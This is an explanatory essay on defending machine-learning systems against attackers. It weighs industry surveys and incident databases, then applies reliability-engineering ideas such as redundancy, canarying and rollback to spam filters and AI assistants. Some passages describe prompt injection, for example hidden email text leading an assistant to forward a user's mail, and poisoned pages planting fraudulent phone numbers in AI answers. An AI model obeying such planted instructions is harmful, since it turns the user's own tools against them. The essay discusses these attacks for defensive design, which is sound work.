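Surveys of people who build or protect these systems show what worries them rather than what has happened to them. The best-known, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), is based on interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as finance or healthcare. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems and said they lacked the tools to do so. One analyst, more concerned about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

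Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, six chose theft of the model and two chose adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abuse, and within a day it began posting abuse itself.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews that provided evidence of attacks on AI in real use, and describes the attacks as rudimentary. That agrees with Apruzzese's argument, although 15 interviews cannot establish how common the attacks were. Appel (2025) reviewed later work in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that, as in 2020, most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and stolen models. In one of the studies Appel reviewed, 24% of practitioners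 had not heard of any of four common types of attack, which makes them unlikely to report one.

The newest comparison, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link to concern. The p-values were 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for experience in machine learning, so in a sample this small, one or two different answers could have reversed the result. The academic half of the study tested whether hacking exercises interested students in the subject, and provides no evidence about attackers.

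### What the incident databases count

The case studies in MITRE ATLAS come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, according to CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that helps develop the catalogue. ATLAS lists the Cylance bypass as an exercise. It also includes a real attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system, which caused losses of more than $77 million (MITRE, 2023). That case shows that deceiving a model can be very profitable, but not that the attackers optimised anything.

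MITRE listed 33 case studies in October 2025, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, later counted 57. This 73% increase doesn't measure growth in attacks, because MITRE had recruited more contributors and moved to monthly releases. Each case also counts once, whether it affected one laboratory computer or millions of customers. EC-Council calls all 57 cases "real-world", a label that doesn't separate exercises from crimes. Anyone can report an incident through another MITRE scheme, but the anonymised data goes to a group of trusted contributors, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a rate.

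The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that counts AI incidents reported in the news. Its software searches a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. The count leaves out attacks that no journalist covers, and according to OECD's *AI Incidents*, incidents in the media are probably only a small subset of the total. The OECD's trend analysis measures each subject's share of coverage, so attacks on spam filters could double while their share fell, if newspapers wrote much more about deepfakes.

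The entries themselves need checking. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. Because Microsoft had tracked attempts, the entry also classes the case as harm that has occurred.

### Figures from 2026

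Microsoft's count is among the more useful public figures from 2026 because it covers a stated period and source, but it does not include the total number of links examined, which is needed to calculate a rate. Similarly, the reports of prompt injection from Sublime Security and Barracuda do not give the share of malicious email that contains an injection.

Research on newer products doesn't show how often real attackers use these methods either. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews 34 studies relevant to AI systems that search the web in several rounds and write a report. About 56% of the studies used simulated or stored collections of pages, and 32% used the live web. None followed a poisoned page through a commercial research agent to its final report. The studies also used more than ten incompatible measures of success, such as how often a system cited a planted page or how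 far a page rose in a ranking, so even their laboratory results are hard to combine.

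## What the cases show about reliability engineering

Engineers have to decide how much protection a system needs without knowing how often anyone will attack it. For accidental failures they can use reliability engineering, a set of methods for estimating how often a system will fail, keeping failures rare and fixing them quickly. Some of its calculations are no longer valid when someone causes the failures on purpose.

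### How engineers estimate failure

The basic measure is a failure rate. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, gives the example of a system that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims to answer 99.99% of them. It can fail 250 times a day and still meet its target.

Google gives each service an error budget, which is the share of requests that may fail in a quarter. It does not aim for 100% reliability, because each step towards that can cost 100 times as much as the one before. With a target of 99.999%, the budget is 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of requests fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, they pause releases and work on making the service more reliable.

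Redundancy means having a spare part that takes over when another fails. If each of two parts fails once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, even without an attacker. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from 2012, when Google told thousands of employees that the wifi password on its buses had changed. So many of them opened the internal password manager that its main copy stopped responding. The system sent the traffic to the second copy, which promptly failed in the same way.

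### When an attacker chooses the input

A spam filter that missed 1% of spam in past mail can be expected to miss about 1% next week only if next week's mail is similar. If a second filter also misses 1%, and the two filters' errors are independent, both will miss the same message only 0.01% of the time. Out of a million spam messages, 10,000 get past one filter and about 100 get past both.

A spammer who finds one of those 100 messages can send it a million times, and if the filters always treat the same message the same way, every copy gets through. The 0.01% was the correct average for ordinary spam, but the spammer needs only the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction between accuracy, which is average performance, and robustness, which is worst-case performance.

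Finding such a message may not take long. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past a single filter, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

With both filters in place, the spammer needs about 30,000 tries for the same chance. The second filter therefore makes the attack 100 times as much work, provided that the spammer learns only whether a message arrived.

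Most of that benefit disappears if the service reveals which filter blocked the message. Suppose one filter checks the wording and the other checks the web address in the link. The spammer can change the wording until the first filter accepts it, which takes 100 tries on average, then keep that wording and change the address until the second filter accepts it. This takes about 200 tries, compared with an average of 10,000 for a spammer who has to get both right at once.

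Some security specialists object to such calculations because attacks are deliberate, not random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know when an attack will come or what form it will take, and that probability is the right way to reason about that. They accept that the numbers will often be educated guesses. They also point out that attacks follow a different pattern from accidents. Once intruders discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so the time before the first success and the rate of attacks afterwards need separate estimates.

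### Why layers fail together

Littlewood and Strigini use a formula from research on software reliability to show what the simple multiplication leaves out. Let *θ*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the probability that filter A misses a particular attack *x*, and let *Q*<sub>A</sub> be the average of this over all attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. Filter B has its own *θ*<sub>B</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub>. Then

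P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the attacks that A misses tend to be the ones that B misses too. Suppose 1% of spam puts its text into a picture, and that neither filter can read pictures but both catch everything else. Each filter then misses 1% of spam, and so does the pair. The product of their miss rates is only 0.0001, so the covariance, which here reflects their shared weakness, is 0.0099 and accounts for nearly all of the pair's miss rate. If B could read pictures but missed a different 1% of spam, the covariance would be −0.0001 and the pair would miss nothing.

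In some experiments with separately written versions of the same program, the covariance was much larger than the product. Pairs were still a lot more reliable on average than single versions, but the improvement was smaller than the multiplication suggested.

The attack on Magika illustrates how large the effect can be for neural networks. Magika misidentifies about 1% of ordinary files. If two separately trained copies made independent errors, a file altered to fool one copy would fool the other about 1% of the time. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, files with ten changed bytes fooled the other copy 35% of the time, and far more often when the attacker had prepared the attack on many copies. A second copy of the same kind of network is therefore a poor extra defense against an attacker, even if it helps with accidental errors.

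### Accidents and attacks in one taxonomy

Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. The paper lists 11 kinds of deliberate failure and six kinds of accidental failure. For each deliberate kind, it indicates whether the attacker breaks a technical rule about access.

In seven of the 11 types of attack, the attacker does not break any access rules. These include changing an input, poisoning training data and copying a model by sending it queries. In one example, researchers sent 1,150 queries in ten minutes to copy a model that predicted credit risk, and an ordinary customer could have sent every one of them. The other four types, such as tampering with a model while someone downloads it, do break access rules. Passwords, permissions and access logs are useful against those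 four but may not reveal the other seven.

Accidental failures can come from a change in the kind of input a system receives, ordinary damage such as noise or tilt in an image, or testing under unrealistic conditions. They also occur on natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. An attacker can collect these inputs and use them. Fixing such errors through ordinary reliability work makes an attacker search longer, but it does not protect against an attacker who already knows of an error that remains, even if it is the only one left.

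The 2019 taxonomy came before assistants that read email and use tools. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 kinds of failure in applications built on language models and sorts them by where they arise: in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system. A prompt injection can span these categories, entering through the context and doing damage when the assistant calls a tool, so a team that tests each part separately could miss it.

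Sometimes every part of a system works as intended and the result is still harmful. A search engine can retrieve a page that matches a question, and a model can summarise it accurately, yet the user gets a fraudster's phone number. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to major outages in which no single component fails. Google is using System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for such problems in advance. The method examines which interactions between parts could cause harm, not only which parts might break. It comes from research on accidents, but an attacker can exploit the same interactions.

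For each entry point, the table lists an assumption that fails and a control that depends on that assumption less or not at all.

| Entry point | Assumption that an attacker breaks | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an email | New spam resembles the spam in the tests | Frequent retraining, and evidence besides the words |
| Training data and user reports | Wrong labels are honest mistakes that mostly cancel out | A limit on each reporter's influence, and a golden dataset |
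| File-type identification | Misrouted files are a random sample of all files | A secret key in preprocessing, and extra scans for doubtful files |
| Hidden text in an email | The model and the reader receive the same text | Removal of invisible text, and limits on the assistant's tools |
| Links between pages | Each link is someone's independent judgement | No credit for links from artificial networks |
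| Pages retrieved for an AI answer | Pages that agree have separate sources | Contact details only from a checked source |
| Microphone | A command comes from someone entitled to give it | Audio fingerprints for broadcasts, and confirmation on the owner's phone |
| Uploaded recordings | Distortion in the sound is accidental | Monitoring of the model's attention, and confirmation before it sends anything |

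### A threat model for every component

A control is useful only if someone has noticed that a component needs it. *Schneider on Security* recommends deciding on the threats first, because a team that starts by designing defences may protect the system against the wrong adversary. This applies even to a component that makes no security decisions itself, such as a file identifier. Nasr and colleagues expect more such cases as companies build models into products that don't appear to contain any.

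Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to change how it develops software across the company. It gave its engineers a threat model to work through before releasing a machine-learning system, and a scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in models alongside those in ordinary software. Few other companies seem to have done as much at the time. In the interviews published the following year, most organisations said they lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

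Part of the work can now be automated. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes software that ranks the risks to a system from one possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The system's owner answers questions about the system and the attacker, and the software combines the answers about feasibility and harm with the success rates of similar attacks in published studies. The paper reports that, on six applications including an email security system, the software's results agreed closely with the judgments of experts in attacks on machine learning.

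The ranking may help a team decide what to examine first, but it can't predict how often an attack will happen or succeed, because agreement with experts doesn't show what attackers do and many published success rates come from laboratory tests that leave out much of the difficulty. A threat model also covers only the attacks the team can imagine. It takes time to write, and someone has to revise it when a component takes on a new role.

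### Choosing layers that differ

Littlewood and Strigini advise against simply combining the two best detectors, because a weaker second detector can improve the pair more if it catches what the first one misses.

In an invented example, 95% of spam contains ordinary text and 5% puts its text into pictures. Filter A misses 2% of the text spam and 60% of the picture spam. Filter B, which works in a similar way, misses 3% and 50%. Filter C looks only at the sender's reputation and misses 10% of both kinds. On its own, C is the worst, missing 10% of all spam, compared with 4.9% for A and 5.4% for B. But if the filters' errors are independent within each kind of spam, A and B together miss 1.6%, while A and C together miss only 0.5%.

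The difference grows once spammers adapt. If they put all their text into pictures, A and B together miss 30%, while A and C together miss 6%. Results for each kind of attack are more useful than one overall rate because attackers control the mix of attacks.

Layers that use different kinds of evidence can still fail together. Vassilev and colleagues report that models which combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, are not necessarily harder to attack. An attack can succeed by altering only one kind of input.

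More layers also cause more false alarms. If either of two filters can block a message, and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, together they may wrongly block up to 0.2%. For a service that handles 100 million legitimate messages a day, the second filter could send up to 100,000 more of them to spam folders. The service could require both filters to agree before it blocks a message, but then a spammer has to fool only one of them.

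### What limits on probing achieve

The calculation of 300 tries assumed that nobody stops the spammer from trying. Suppose that after each failed try there is a 5% chance that the service closes the account. The chance of success before that happens is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

A spammer would then need 17 accounts for a 95% chance of finding a message that gets through. The limit adds $17 to the cost of the attack if accounts cost $1 each on the black market, or $850 if each one requires a new phone number and costs $50. The effectiveness of a limit on probing therefore depends largely on the price of accounts, which the service can only partly control.

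Such limits also depend on attackers having to test on the live service. Bursztein describes underground businesses that test malicious files against all the antivirus products for their customers, and others that disguise files and offer a warranty against detection. These customers do much of their testing before they send anything to the mail service.

Defenses against these attacks can also inconvenience honest users. Someone emailing invitations to a large event may reach a sending limit, and a service that reveals little about its decisions can't explain to users why it blocked their mail.

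### Staged release and rollback

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that Google's reliability engineers assume every new version may contain bugs, because testing before release misses some that appear only in real use. A common precaution, called canarying, is to give the new version to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. If the new version does badly, engineers can roll back to the old one.

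Canarying, or trying a change on a small share of traffic before full release, works well when that share resembles the rest. But an attack may be too rare to show up in the trial. Suppose a mail service handles 100 million messages a day and tries a new filter on 1% of them. If an attacker sends 300 carefully prepared messages that day, only about three will be in the trial, too few to noticeably change any average. The attacker could also wait until the release is complete.

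Rollback requires an earlier version that engineers can trust. If someone has been poisoning a filter for 20 weeks, last week's version is poisoned too. Restoring a version from before the attack removes the damage, but also everything the filter has since learned about new spam. To be able to roll back, the service has to store old models and record which data each one was trained on.

Pausing releases when the error budget runs out makes sense if new releases are causing the failures, but a service under attack may need a new release to recover. *The War Against Spam* reports that the source and content of spam can change hourly in a determined campaign, so a filter has to adapt quickly. A strict pause would let attackers delay the update that stops them, since the errors they cause also count against the budget. A team can avoid this by exempting security updates, though it then has to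 release them quickly while the service is already unreliable.

### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring can reveal an attack that nobody predicted. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, people tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Google hadn't foreseen this, but Bursztein reports that it was already monitoring for unusual behaviour. Mining uses a computer so differently from normal work that the change was obvious, and Google curbed the abuse.

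A single phishing email does not noticeably change the volume of messages, so monitoring volume will not catch it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, so adding a detector does not avoid the original problem. Monitoring is better at finding campaigns, because attackers who want a large profit usually have to send many messages, open many accounts or publish many pages. An alarm for unusual volume forces them to do less or spread their activity over a longer time. It also goes off for harmless events, such as a shop's holiday sale, and someone has to investigate each time.

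To limit the damage after an alarm has gone off, Bursztein recommends building controls that can delay or stop processing while engineers repair a classifier, and testing the procedure before anyone needs it. A team can be unprepared for a failure because its system has rarely failed. When Google's password manager failed in 2012 after five years without an outage, the engineer on duty had never dealt with a failure in it.

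The team also has to decide in advance what happens when a protection stops working. If a mail service delivers attachments unscanned whenever its malware scanner is overloaded, attackers have a reason to overload it. If the service holds the attachments back, the same attack stops people's mail. The service could compromise by holding back only the riskiest file types, but it would then depend on identifying file types correctly.

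### Limiting what a model may do

Most of these practices make a wrong decision less likely or easier to notice. Another approach limits the harm a wrong decision can do. Vassilev and colleagues write that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, and that designers may therefore assume attacks are possible whenever a model reads material from untrusted sources. They suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrusted material only through a well-defined interface.

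For example, one model could read incoming email but have no tools. It could pass only a date, a time and one of five categories to a second model, which manages the calendar but never receives the email's text. An instruction hidden in an email could then cause an appointment at the wrong time, but it could not make the second model forward the user's mail, because the instruction would never reach that model. The assistant would be less capable, however, because it could not act on a colleague's request that did not fit the permitted fields.

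Security engineers have long known a similar problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate powers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, and the defences they list include limiting tool permissions and requiring human confirmation for important decisions.

Some limits work no matter how often the model is wrong. If ordinary software prevents an assistant from spending more than $100 a day, a hijacked assistant can lose at most $100 a day, however often hijacking succeeds. The software must be free of serious faults and out of the assistant's control. The limit also stops the user from buying a $300 plane ticket without an extra step.

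Human confirmation depends on people reading what they approve, which becomes harder as machines do more. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE* that human review of code cannot keep growing in step with the amount that AI writes. Approvals for an assistant's actions could have the same problem. Someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day may also approve one planted by an attacker, so confirmation probably works best for a few important actions.

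### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks difficult. They want a model to be robust enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system, even if someone could still fool it. In more than a decade, researchers have not found a way to eliminate adversarial examples, so a company that waits for a complete solution will have no defence.

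Suppose a spammer spends $5,000 on finding a way past a filter and earns one cent for each message delivered. The spammer has to deliver 500,000 messages to break even. If the service recognises and blocks the campaign after 100,000, the spammer loses $4,000. The service can make the attack unprofitable either by making the filter harder to beat or by responding sooner.

By the same calculation, the approach fails when one success more than covers the attacker's cost. A fake invoice that persuades one company to pay $50,000 covers it ten times over, however fast the response afterwards. The cost can also fall sharply after the first success. Finding the text that fooled Cylance's antivirus program required taking the product apart, but anyone could then copy the text. A defender should therefore compare the cost of finding a weakness with the total that attackers could gain from it before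 it is fixed.

It is also difficult to know how much harder a defence has made attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often appear very strong and then quickly fail against attacks their inventors had not considered. Gmail's secret key held up well against attacks prepared on other models, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who worked directly on the private model would succeed more often.

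The opposing position is that systems with serious consequences need guarantees that hold even when the model is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves such prompts available. The result does not show how hard they are to find, so a defence could still work by making attacks more difficult. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile because it can make an attack require more effort or skill than many attackers can manage. They suggest that organisations may also need other measures for high-stakes uses.

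Reliability engineers have reached a similar view about accidents. Google's handbook already distinguishes a missing profile picture from a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, and says that shutting down the whole service is appropriate in the second case. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google's engineers write that error budgets suited simple web services, but that some of their products now have "losses that must never occur".

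A guarantee about the model itself would be the strongest protection, but it is mostly impractical. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is so expensive that even aviation and cryptography use it mainly where regulations require it. Vassilev and colleagues say it needs more research before it will work on today's large models. Guarantees are more practical for the software around a model, which can block a payment or keep a door locked whatever the model outputs.

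Making attacks harder is a sensible goal for spam filters and search rankings, where one successful attack usually earns little and the operator can correct the mistake. It is not enough when a single success can empty a bank account or unlock a house. In those situations, there is a stronger case for a fixed limit on the action, even though the limit will sometimes inconvenience the user.

Neither approach fits every serious case. No rule outside the model can decide in general whether an email is spam or a summary is true, and a false summary can cost someone their savings even if the assistant takes no action that a rule could block. A search service could refuse to show a company's phone number unless it came from a checked directory or the company's own website. This would stop many planted numbers, but the service could not show numbers for small businesses that have neither a directory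 listing nor a website.
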